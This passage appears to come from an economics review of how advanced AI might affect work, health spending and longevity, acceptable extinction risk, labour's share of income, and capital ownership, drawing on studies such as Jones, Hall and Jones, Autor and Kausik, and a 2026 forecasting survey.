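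People who go from unemployment into retirement provide a cleaner test. In a German study, their life satisfaction rose significantly when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. They were no longer expected to have a job, which suggests that some of the harm of unemployment comes from social expectations. Those expectations could weaken if most people stopped working. A British study also found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner or many people in the region are unemployed. However, job loss raises mortality more where local unemployment is high.

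Most people don't stop working entirely when given a free choice. Between 85 and 89 percent of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies kept working, even though the average prize in one US study was $7.2 million in today's money. Many Swedish winners instead took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or shortened their hours. But the winners in these studies made their choices when nearly everyone they knew had a job.

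People may need only a little work to get some of its benefits. Older people who volunteer for one or two hours a week report greater life satisfaction and purpose, and additional hours add little. This fits Keynes's guess that three hours of work a day would satisfy most people. Comparisons of countries with different retirement ages also indicate that stopping work early causes memory and other mental abilities to decline, which satisfaction surveys don't measure.

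Chan and colleagues argue that cash payments such as a basic income would be far from enough, because they don't replace the structure, status and purpose that a job provides. But their review left out studies of basic income, so it can't show how much such payments help. It does include evidence that money protects people who lose work. After plant closures, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets, though attitudes to work also differ. Savings limited the increase in the US but not in Europe.

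The source of income can matter as well as the amount. Many Gulf citizens had well-paid government jobs with light workloads, and public-sector workers in Arab countries report being happier than those in private firms. After oil prices crashed in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies and often repressed the protests that followed. Spouses who depend on a partner's income face a similar risk. In the US, women's standard of living falls by an average of 45 percent after a divorce past the age of 50, compared with 21 percent for men. People who live on transfers after AGI could have as much free time as people who live on their own capital, but they would have less control over whether it lasted.

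## Models and evidence on health and longer life

Better medicine would give people more years to enjoy their income and free time. To compare this gain with a rise in income, economists study how much money people will give up to lower their risk of dying.

### The price of a longer life

Suppose workers will accept a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year only if it pays $500 more a year. If 10,000 people take such jobs, an average of one more will die each year, and together they will earn an extra $5 million a year. Economists call this $5 million the value of a statistical life. The example is from Murphy and Topel's *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006).

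The value of a statistical life measures how people trade money against small risks of death, and someone facing certain death might pay far more. US agencies use it to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost. The US Department of Transportation's estimate rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025 because prices and real incomes rose.

Murphy and Topel use such figures to estimate the value of a single year of life. It is higher than a year's income, because people also value their free time and because most of what they buy is worth more to them than it costs. Their formula is

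value of a year = full income + surplus × full consumption.

Full consumption includes free time, valued at the person's hourly wage. The surplus is the benefit from each dollar of consumption beyond the dollar itself. A 50-year-old man who earns $30 an hour and has 4,000 waking hours a year for work and leisure has a full income of $120,000. If he saves nothing, his full consumption is the same. Murphy and Topel put the surplus at $2.11 per dollar, so a year of his life is worth about $373,000. Other plausible assumptions give values from $169,000 to $731,000.

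By this method, the roughly 30 years added to life expectancy during the twentieth century were worth over $1.2 million to the average American in 2000. To check whether such numbers are reasonable, Murphy and Topel imagine offering a 30-year-old man $1 million to accept the life expectancy of 1900, which was 11 years shorter at his age. They estimate that he would find the two options about equally good. They value a cure for cancer at about $50 trillion for current and future Americans.

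Cures are also worth more together than separately. Suppose a person faces a 50 percent chance of dying from heart disease at 70 and, independently, a 50 percent chance of dying from cancer, and would live ten more years if they escaped both. Curing either disease alone raises the chance of escaping both from 25 to 50 percent and adds 2.5 years of life on average, while curing both adds 7.5. Murphy and Topel find that falling death rates since 1970 have raised the value of further medical progress by about 18 percent. The same effect would raise the value of AI that made progress against many diseases at once.

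### Why richer people might spend more on health

A third car adds less to a person's life than the first one did, but an extra year of life gives them another year to enjoy everything they own. Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, use this idea to explain why Americans spent 5.2 percent of their resources on health care in 1950 and 15.4 percent in 2000. In their simplest model, people divide their income between health care, which lengthens life, and everything else. The best division satisfies

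health spending / other consumption = e × v,

where e is the percentage by which life gets longer when health spending rises by 1 percent, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption.

Suppose 10 percent more health spending lengthens life by 0.3 percent, or about three months, so that e is 0.03. With γ at 2 and a year of life worth six years of consumption today, the best division changes as follows.

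| Income (today = 1) | Consumption other than health (today = 1) | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Health's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 15% |
| 2.4 | 2 | 13 | 28% |
| 26 | 10 | 69 | 67% |

If AGI made people 26 times richer, they would do best to spend two-thirds of their income on health. With γ = 1, health's share would reach only 20 percent by the time other consumption had risen tenfold.

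But all this spending wouldn't buy much extra life. In the last row, people spend about 115 times as much on health as today and live only 15 percent longer. Hall and Jones's full model, which treats each age group separately, also combines high spending with small gains. The best share of GDP to spend on health in 2050 is between 23 and 45 percent, and above 30 percent in most versions of the model, yet life expectancy reaches only about 81.5 years. It would reach 85.5 if it had kept rising at its pace from 1950 to 2000, and Hall and Jones suspect that they overstated how quickly returns to health spending diminish.

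The evidence for Hall and Jones's explanation is mixed. Health's share of GDP has risen in almost every rich country, despite very different health systems. But within the United States, people's health spending rises less than proportionally with their income. Hall and Jones reply that insurance limits individual choice, which could hide the effect. Insurance can also lead people to use treatments that cost more than they are worth. Murphy and Topel find that, overall, the longer lives gained since 1970 were worth much more than the added cost of health care, but not for elderly women.

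### How much risk a longer life would justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones uses the same reasoning to ask how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for AI that could raise growth to 10 percent a year.

In the first version of the model, each year of using the AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six years of consumption, so the risk is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and they should stop using the AI when it is worth ten.

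| γ | Years of using the AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

A risk of 2 percent a year is as bad for the average American as losing 12 percent of their consumption, so they should never start, whatever γ is. Someone with half the average consumption may disagree. If γ is 2, a year of that person's life is worth only 2.5 years of their own consumption, so the same risk is as bad for them as losing 5 percent of their consumption. Jones concludes that poor people and poor countries may be willing to take larger risks for growth.

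#### Adding lower mortality

The second version has a single risk, which people face when they first switch the AI on. If they survive, the AI may also lower death rates. Jones assumes that 1 percent of people die each year without AI, which gives a life expectancy of 100, and that a planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year after allowing for births. With γ at 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, as in the earlier example. If m is the death rate and g is the growth rate of consumption, total welfare is proportional to

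7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g).

Without AI, growth is 2 percent and welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. With 10 percent growth and the same death rate, welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7. The planner should therefore accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. The next table gives the largest acceptable risk in other cases. The 2 percent growth row applies Jones's formula to a case he doesn't report.

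| What AI does | Welfare (γ = 2) | Largest acceptable risk (γ = 2) | Largest acceptable risk (γ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises growth to 10% | 341.7 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Makes consumption infinite at once | 350.0 | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Halves the death rate, growth stays at 2% | 438.1 | 25.8% | 25.4% |
| Halves the death rate and raises growth to 10% | 458.0 | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Halves the death rate and makes consumption infinite | 466.7 | 30.4% | 26.9% |

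Even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction, because utility can't exceed 7. Halving the death rate justifies a risk of about 25 percent, even if AI does nothing for growth. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change how long people can expect to live. But with γ close to 1, 10 percent growth alone would justify a 35 percent risk.

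The result also depends on how much the planner cares about the future. If γ is 2 and consumption becomes infinite, discounting the future much less lowers the largest acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent when death rates stay the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. When death rates halve, it raises the largest acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. Part of this rise comes from Jones's assumption that birth rates stay the same, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

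The planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse and would accept less risk. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a Stanford article about this work, Jones cautions that the results are not a forecast or a recommendation.

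Growiec and Prettner (2026) build on Jones's model in *The Economics of p(doom)* and find that a planner would give up a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction. If some risk always remained, the planner might prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work. In their analysis, this result fails only if utility from consumption has no upper limit. Jones's table suggests that it could also fail if life expectancy rose enough.

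### Whether medicine could improve that much

Jones assumes the halved death rate rather than deriving it from a model of medical research. He reasons that AI able to raise growth to 10 percent would probably also produce cures. He also assumes that people of every age have the same chance of dying in a given year, which Hall and Jones call unrealistic in their own simple model. Under this assumption, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

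In reality, an adult's risk of death roughly doubles every eight years. Halving it at every age would make a 68-year-old about as safe as a 60-year-old is now, and add only about eight years to life. To double the length of life, medicine would have to slow or reverse ageing. If AI raised life expectancy in Jones's model from 100 to 110 years and growth to 10 percent, the largest acceptable risk would be 9 percent instead of 29 percent.

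Past medical progress gives little sign of this. US life expectancy rose by 1.7 years a decade between 1950 and 2000, and at that pace it would take about 450 years to double. Hall and Jones also estimate how death rates at each age respond to medical inputs, meaning health spending adjusted for better technology. Halving the death rate would take between 6 and 16 times as much input for the most responsive age groups, the very young and the middle-aged, and about 15 million times as much for the oldest group. The data can't support a figure that large, but it shows how little past medicine has done for very old people. AI would have to find new kinds of treatment, since more of the existing kinds would hardly help.

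#### AI and drug trials

AI has not yet produced such treatments. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, with a decision due in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug is disputed, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Approval would be good evidence that AI can help design medicines, but a psoriasis drug would do little to lengthen life. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) also argue that claims about AI have so far exceeded its results.

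The tracker's figures on clinical trials show where AI would need to help. About 70 percent of drugs pass phase 1, which tests safety. About 33 percent of the remaining drugs pass phase 2, which looks for signs that they work, and 25 to 30 percent of those pass phase 3, which tests them on up to 3,000 patients. Only 6 or 7 percent of drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. Together the phases take roughly two to seven years, and the regulator's review comes after that.

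If AI doubled the number of drugs that enter trials, twice as many might succeed, but companies would also have to run twice as many trials. Doubling the pass rate in phase 2 would increase approvals as much without any additional phase 1 or phase 2 trials. This requires AI to predict what a drug will do in a human body, which is harder than proposing new molecules. Some AI-designed drugs have already failed, including one in phase 1 and another in an early phase 2 trial.

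Much of the delay in developing new drugs comes from waiting to see what happens to patients, and faster computers can't shorten that wait directly. Regulators could approve drugs on less evidence, but then more drugs that are harmful or useless would reach patients. The wait is longest for drugs against ageing, because a trial that counted deaths among healthy 50-year-olds could take decades. Researchers are therefore looking for biological measurements that change quickly and predict how long people will live.

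#### What slower ageing might be worth

One such measurement is DunedinPACE, which uses chemical marks on DNA to estimate how fast a person is ageing. Felizzi (2025), in *Economic impact of biomarker-based aging interventions on healthcare costs and individual value*, models what would happen if people could control this pace from age 50. In the model, slower ageing makes people less frail. Frail people die at 2.4 times the rate of others and need about twice as much health care spending.

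In the most optimistic scenario, a treatment that slows ageing saves the Swiss health system up to 131,608 francs per person over 40 years. People would be willing to pay up to 6.7 million francs for the longer life and better health, about 50 times as much. Savings in health budgets would therefore greatly understate what the treatment is worth.

The 6.7 million figure is probably too high. It exceeds the $5 million at which Murphy and Topel value all of a 50-year-old's remaining life, although prices and incomes have risen since their study. Felizzi also assumes that a treatment that improves the DNA measurement would make people less frail. The measurement is linked to frailty in data on older people, but it could be a symptom of ageing and not a cause.

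### Who would live longer

Richer people already live longer. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues found in a 2016 study that, at age 40, the richest 1 percent of American men could expect to live 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1 percent. For women, the gap was 10.1 years. Money doesn't explain the whole gap, since poor health also lowers earnings and smoking is more common among the poor. National life expectancy can also rise while many people gain almost nothing. Between 2001 and 2014, life expectancy rose by more than two years for the richest 5 percent and by less than four months for the poorest 5 percent.

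Unequal ownership of capital could widen the gap in lifespan between rich and poor, because rich people would pay much more for extra life. With average consumption at $40,000 and γ at 2, a year of life is worth $240,000 to the average person. It is worth $50,000 to someone who consumes half as much, and about $28 million to someone who consumes ten times as much. A company with a patent on a treatment for ageing might earn more by selling it to a few rich people than by selling it cheaply to everyone. Estimates like Murphy and Topel's $50 trillion for a cancer cure can't show how widely people would share the benefit, because they add up what everyone would pay.

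Treatments can become cheap quickly once several companies make them. In 2000, combination drugs for HIV cost more than $10,000 per patient a year. In 2001, the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for $350. Even so, few Africans with HIV received treatment until foreign donors began paying for it on a large scale a few years later. A pill that is cheap to copy could spread in the same way, while a treatment that needs constant monitoring or skilled surgeons would remain expensive unless machines could do that work.

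#### Paying for longer retirements

People who live longer also need an income for longer. Suppose someone works from age 20 to 65 at a constant wage and wants to consume the same amount every year until death. The next table shows how much of their pay they have to save.

| Age at death | No return on savings | 2% return | 5% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 31% | 18% | 7% |
| 105 | 47% | 27% | 9% |
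| 200 | 75% | 39% | 11% |

At a 5 percent return, a worker can fund even a 135-year retirement by saving only 11 percent of pay, because most of the money comes from returns. If AI raises the return on capital, people who can save will easily afford long retirements. Healthier people could also work longer, unless machines had taken their jobs. Someone who loses their wages at 40 and owns little capital could neither fund a long retirement nor work longer, and a longer life would mean more years of depending on relatives or public support.

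Longer lives also affect the return on capital. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, people pay for retirement entirely from their own savings. When the chance of surviving into retirement rises by about 1 percent, workers cut consumption by 0.2 percent to save more. The additional savings pay for more machines, which eventually raises wages by about 0.14 percent but lowers the return on capital. Better AI raises the return because it gives investors more profitable uses for savings. The two changes are separate in the model, so it can't show what would happen if AI lengthened people's lives.

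The paper reports that longer life at first lowers welfare by about ten times as much as better AI raises it. This is weak evidence that people would be worse off, because the model values an extra year of retirement at the logarithm of consumption, without the constant ū that Jones sets to match what people will pay to avoid death. The value of being alive therefore depends on the units used to measure consumption, and could be negative. The model is more useful for showing that the people who lose at first are workers who have to save for a longer retirement before the extra machines have raised their wages.

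## The historical record on wages, income shares and capital ownership

In 1939 Keynes called the stability of labour's share of income "a bit of a miracle". In the United States, the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until about 2001, according to *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026), an article about a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share in developed countries has historically been between 20 and 40 percent.

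Jones and Tonetti found that improvements in machines helped keep capital's and labor's shares of income stable even as automation spread. Trammell and Patel add that countries with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as one would expect if workers and machines are complements. Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century were an exception. They had less capital relative to output than before or since, yet capital's share was also lower, possibly because capital was regulated unusually strictly.

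### How much of the recent decline is real

Labour's share in the US has fallen since then, but the timing depends on the measure. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits fell from 58 percent of gross domestic income (all income earned in producing the country's output) in 1980 to 51.4 percent in late 2025, while corporate profits rose from 7.2 to 11.7 percent. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, workers' share of nonfarm business output, was still 63.9 percent in early 2000.

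The Bureau's measure includes the self-employed, whose income is partly pay and partly a return on their equipment. To separate the two, the Bureau assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly wage as employees. If employees earn $30 an hour, a plumber who works 2,000 hours and makes $100,000 has $60,000 of labour income and $40,000 of capital income. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found in 2013 that this method accounted for about a third of the fall in the Bureau's measure.

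Many owner-managers take their income as profit instead of salary because they pay less tax that way. Matthew Smith and colleagues calculate that this explains about a third of the fall in the corporate sector's labour share since 1978. They find that such a firm's profits drop by three-quarters when its owner retires or dies early, so most of the profit was pay for the owner's work.

Another part of the decline comes from changes in national accounting. Statisticians used to treat software and research as running costs, but now count them as investment. Suppose a firm's measured output is 100, its workers receive 60, and it spends 5 on writing its own software. Under the new rules, its output is 105 and labour's share falls from 60 to 57 percent, although nobody's pay has changed. Dongya Koh and colleagues concluded in 2020 that this change explained the entire decline in the US labour share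 until then.

Matthew Rognlie's work points to housing as another cause. After subtracting wear and tear, he found that housing accounted for nearly all of the long-run rise in capital's share in large rich countries. When Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton later removed housing and treated self-employment consistently across countries, they found a clear fall in labour's share in the US and Canada but little change in other advanced economies.

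Market power could explain some of what remains. Jan De Loecker and colleagues estimate that the average US firm charged 21 percent more than its marginal cost in 1980 and 61 percent more in 2016. Critics reply that most of this rise disappears if marketing and management are counted as production costs. The dispute matters for forecasts about AI because automation makes the economy more productive, while a firm that uses market power to raise prices takes income from workers and customers without producing more.

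The corrections overlap, so they can't be added together. Barr thinks that changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain part of the decline in the US labour share, but that a downward trend remains.

### When wages lagged behind output

Theory suggests that wages eventually catch up after a wave of automation, as long as production still needs people. In the Industrial Revolution, the catch-up took about 60 years to begin, longer than most working lives. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

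Allen's explanation resembles the models in which investors add machines slowly. In his account, new technology raised demand for capital, which was scarce, so profits rose first. Owners reinvested the profits, and wages grew faster once there was enough capital. But England's population also roughly doubled in the first half of the nineteenth century, and wars and poor harvests raised food prices, so machines weren't the only reason for low wages. Gregory Clark's wage figures show more growth in the early decades than Allen's do.

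Some workers never benefited from the catch-up. Handloom weavers' real wages fell by more than half in the early nineteenth century, and power looms later eliminated most of their jobs.

Competition from Chinese imports is a more recent example with much better data. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that it reduced US employment by 2 to 2.4 million jobs from 1999 to 2011. David Autor and colleagues followed individual manufacturing workers from 1992 to 2007. Workers in industries at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports earned less in total over those years than workers in industries at the 25th percentile, and the difference equaled 46 percent of one year's initial pay. High earners mostly moved to other employers without losing much, and low earners bore most of the loss.

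Employment in the affected towns started to recover after 2010, but the new jobs mostly went to young people, immigrants and others who had not worked in the old factories. Government help was small compared with the losses. For every $1,000 of additional Chinese imports per worker, an area's household wages fell by about $550 a year per working-age adult, and government transfers rose by about $58 per person.

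Lorenzo Caliendo and colleagues estimate that the country as a whole still gained, by about 0.2 percent of consumption on average, so the winners could in principle have compensated the losers. The job losses were less than 2 percent of US employment over 12 years. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for AI, about 8 percent fewer people have jobs after three and a half years.

### Whether a lower labour share has raised wages

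Autor is also a co-author of a more optimistic paper about automation. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labour share has raised American wages and would raise them further. Automation reduces the labour share but increases output per hour, and the wage is the product of the two, so there is some labour share at which the wage is highest. Autor and Kausik prove that, with competition and constant returns to scale, this share depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one, their formula becomes

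wage = A × λ × k^(1−λ),

where λ is the labour share, k is capital per hour of work and A is the level of technology. The wage is highest when λ = 1/ln k. The US estimates imply that k averaged about $180, which puts the best labour share at 19 percent, far below the actual share.

Autor and Kausik use an elasticity estimated from the data (0.92 for the US) and find that a 1 percent fall in the labour share raises US wages by 2.4 percent. The share fell by an average of 0.1 percent a year between 1954 and 2019, which would have added about 0.24 percentage points a year to wage growth, or 16 percent of total real wage growth.

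They also find that the labour share is too high in eleven other industrialised countries, though with less data and a much less precise estimate of the elasticity. In those countries the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021. By the same reasoning, this slowed wage growth by about 6 percent.

However, these results depend heavily on the assumed cost of machines. The formula measures capital in dollars and labour in hours, and treats one unit of each as roughly interchangeable when machines take over a task, so equipment costing about $1,800 could replace someone who works 1,800 hours a year. Autor and Kausik don't estimate this exchange rate from data. The next table shows what happens to wages if the equipment costs $180,000 instead, with the same amount of capital per hour of work in every row.

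| Labour share | Wage if replacing a worker takes $1,800 of equipment | Wage if it takes $180,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 188 | 75 |
| 19% | 266 | 40 |
| 5% | 145 | 12 |
| 1% | 36 | 2 |

Automation with the more expensive equipment lowers wages from the start. In a simple task-based model with a fixed capital stock and an elasticity of one, automating a task raises the average wage only if the machine costs less than about a fifth as much as the worker. In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, AI cuts the cost of a task by only a quarter to a half. With such savings, wages could still rise in the long run if investors added machines, as in Caselli and Manning's argument.

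The 16 percent figure also depends on the assumption that technology or investment caused the labour share to fall. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that if market power caused it, the fall would have lowered wages.

The data can't show what full automation would do either, because the US labour share moved by only about four percentage points between 1954 and 2019, and people remained essential to production throughout. Even in the favourable column, wages start to fall once the labour share drops below 19 percent, and they approach zero as the share approaches zero. Whether new investment would prevent that depends on factors discussed earlier, such as the cost of robots and whether land becomes scarce.

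### Who owns the capital now

The Federal Reserve surveys American families about their wealth every three years. According to EconoTimes, the 2025 survey found that the richest tenth of households held nearly three-quarters of all wealth and the poorer half held about 2 percent. The richest 1 percent held about a third, worth nearly $60 trillion, and the richest 0.1 percent held a sixth. The median household had $215,000 in wealth. If additional capital income went to households in proportion to their wealth, the richest tenth would get almost $75 of every $100 and the poorer half about $2.

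Most American families own shares, but usually not many. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) reports that 58 percent of families held shares in 2022, directly or through pension accounts and funds, but that the median holding in the poorer half was $12,600. At the 6.5 percent return that Korinek and colleagues assume, that would earn about $820 a year. The richest 1 percent own more than half of all household stock wealth, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). Families between the middle and the top tenth hold 17 percent of publicly traded shares.

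About two-thirds of families own their home and a little over half have a retirement account, but the richest 1 percent hold roughly half of all private business wealth. Barr notes that housing, a common middle-class asset, has grown more slowly in value than businesses have.

Families headed by someone aged 75 or over are now the wealthiest age group, and the youngest families became poorer between 2022 and 2025, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, this pattern makes a sudden improvement in machines good for the old and bad for later generations.

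Measures of income shares leave out gains in the value of stocks, which can be large. American households' stock portfolios grew by $10.3 trillion in 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). That equals about two-thirds of the total pay and benefits American employees received in a year.

#### Whether the rich earn higher returns

Trammell and Patel argue that inequality would keep growing after full automation, partly because the rich earn higher returns. They cite Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. Andreas Fagereng and colleagues found a similar pattern across a whole population, using Norwegian tax records. Wealthier people earned higher returns, and the differences persisted for years and existed even within the same type of asset.

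Laurent Bach, Laurent Calvet and Paolo Sodini found a similar pattern in Sweden, but attributed it mainly to the rich taking more risk. If they are right, and the best investments are available on public markets, a small saver could get much of the same return by buying a broad share fund. But a family with $12,600 may need to keep it safe for emergencies. In a separate Federal Reserve survey, 31 percent of people didn't have the cash to cover an unexpected expense of $500.

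### How much innovators have kept

In a 2004 paper, William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. He estimated that innovators captured about 7 percent at first, but competition then eroded their profits by about 20 percent a year.

Suppose an invention saves $100 million every year from now on. The inventor earns $7 million in the first year and 20 percent less each year after that. At a discount rate of 9 percent a year, the inventor's profits are worth about 2 percent of the total savings.

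Nordhaus's figure is an average for the whole economy, and firms that own important patents can do much better. Patrick Kline and colleagues found that when a firm won a valuable patent, its workers received about 30 cents of each dollar of the resulting gain. Most of that went to men and to employees in the top half of the pay scale.

If AI followed the historical pattern, AI companies would keep only a small part of the value it creates. Barr considers this possible if competition turns AI into a cheap commodity, but warns that a few dominant companies could keep much more. A small share for innovators wouldn't guarantee a high labour share, because Nordhaus measured only profits above the normal return on capital, and full automation could raise capital's share through normal returns alone. People would also need some income to benefit from cheap products.

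### Labour's share and AI in 2026

Labour's share of US business output was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). The Bureau had earlier published a lower figure, 52.8 percent for the second quarter, but has since revised its data. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income that quarter. The figure for a year earlier, 51.4 percent, predates the September 2026 revision of the national accounts, so part of that drop may not be real.

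Hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent after consumer price inflation over the year to the third quarter, even as labour's share fell by 1.6 percent, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). Output per hour rose by 2.1 percent. Income inequality among families hasn't clearly risen. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) shows that median family income rose by 7 percent after inflation while average income fell by 6 percent, because incomes fell at the top. But the earlier survey measured income in 2021, when the rich may have had unusually high incomes from selling shares at a profit.

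Scheid (2026), writing for the financial data company S&P Global, attributes the fall in labour's share at least partly to AI. But the effect of AI replacing workers is probably still small. Scaling down Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario to the 1.4 percent of work done with AI in mid-2026 gives a fall in labour's share of about 0.2 percentage points, while the Bureau's measure fell by about 0.9 points in the last year.

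Evidence on jobs is consistent with this estimate. Barr said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI, though he saw signs that it was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Workers that young are a small part of the workforce and earn less than average, so even a large effect on them would barely change labour's share of income.

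AI may already have a larger effect through the investment boom. When companies buy chips for data centres, the chipmaker's profit counts as capital income. This could lower labour's share for a while even if AI automates very little, and competition between chipmakers could later reverse the decline.

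## What economists and the public expect

The models described so far rely on assumptions about how fast AI improves and how widely firms use it. Surveys show what economists, AI researchers and the public expect. Economists mostly expect growth to stay near its present rate, or to be about one percentage point faster if AI overtakes people at most tasks by 2030. People who work on AI expect faster growth than economists do, and both groups expect labour's share of income to fall if AI advances quickly.

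### What economists forecast

The most detailed evidence comes from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average to complete.

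Participants first judged how capable AI would be by the end of 2030. Under slow progress, it is a useful assistant. Under moderate progress, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. Under rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent.

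Participants then forecast the US economy, both overall and for each level of progress. The table gives the median forecasts for 2050.

| | Latest figure at the time | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid progress | AI experts, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
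| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' growth forecasts imply output of $54.7 trillion in 2050 under rapid progress, 25 percent more than in their overall forecast. Multiplying output by labour's share gives labour income about 13 percent higher and capital income about 38 percent higher. The economists' forecast for median household income is only 7 percent higher. This arithmetic is rough because it combines answers to separate questions, but it suggests that economists expect a typical household to gain much less from rapid AI progress than owners of capital do. The AI experts forecast faster growth than the economists but lower median household income.

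The economists were also very uncertain, which the medians don't show. Under rapid progress, the typical economist saw a 10 percent chance that growth in 2050 would be below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it would be above 7 percent. Pooling the economists' answers gives about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults will be in the labour force.

Only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and less cited than those who didn't. Adjusting for experience and location made little difference to the main results. The survey showed historical data next to each question, which may have kept participants' forecasts too close to past trends.

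The economists' median forecast for labour's share in 2030 was 54.3 percent, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics already put the share at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Data revisions make the comparison uncertain. A separate expert panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies. Economists' favourite was retraining for displaced workers, which 72 percent supported. A basic income of $1,000 a month had the support of 37 percent of economists and 48 percent of the public, while 14 percent of economists and 57 percent of the public supported a job guarantee. None of the six policies would have given people a stake in capital, so the survey didn't measure support for that.

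### Published growth forecasts

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 studies published between March 2023 and September 2025. Their estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth run from 0.07 percentage points (Acemoglu) to 30 (*GATE*). The list has a column for labour's share of income, but eight of the 14 entries are marked only as not discussing it, and none gives a figure for how much it will change.

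The 14 studies on the list represent far fewer than 14 independent opinions. Several reuse Acemoglu's method. Acemoglu, the International Monetary Fund and the Penn Wharton Budget Model all assume that automation will be profitable for 23 percent of the tasks AI could do. The Bank for International Settlements took its productivity assumption from two of the other studies.

Some of the highest figures are model results under particular assumptions rather than predictions. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent comes from a scenario in which AI can do everything within 20 years. *GATE* gives 30 percent growth by 2035 at its default settings, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he doesn't expect this in the United States over the next decade.

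Some technologists do make predictions of this kind. Imas notes that Elon Musk, for example, has forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months.

AI companies' spending also indicates what they expect. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a paper by Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter, who assume that companies build data centres until one more would add nothing to profits. The five largest builders spent about $380 billion in 2025, and the paper puts their spending at $1.09 trillion in 2027. For that spending to make sense, the companies must expect productivity in the AI sector to rise by about 170 percent. In the most cautious of the paper's three scenarios, this rise adds about 5 percentage points to US GDP by 2030. The most extreme scenario adds 58 points, but only because it assumes further booms in 2029 and 2030.

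Spending shows what companies expect to earn, which can differ from what the economy will gain. A company might build a data centre mainly to take customers from a rival, and companies have overbuilt before.

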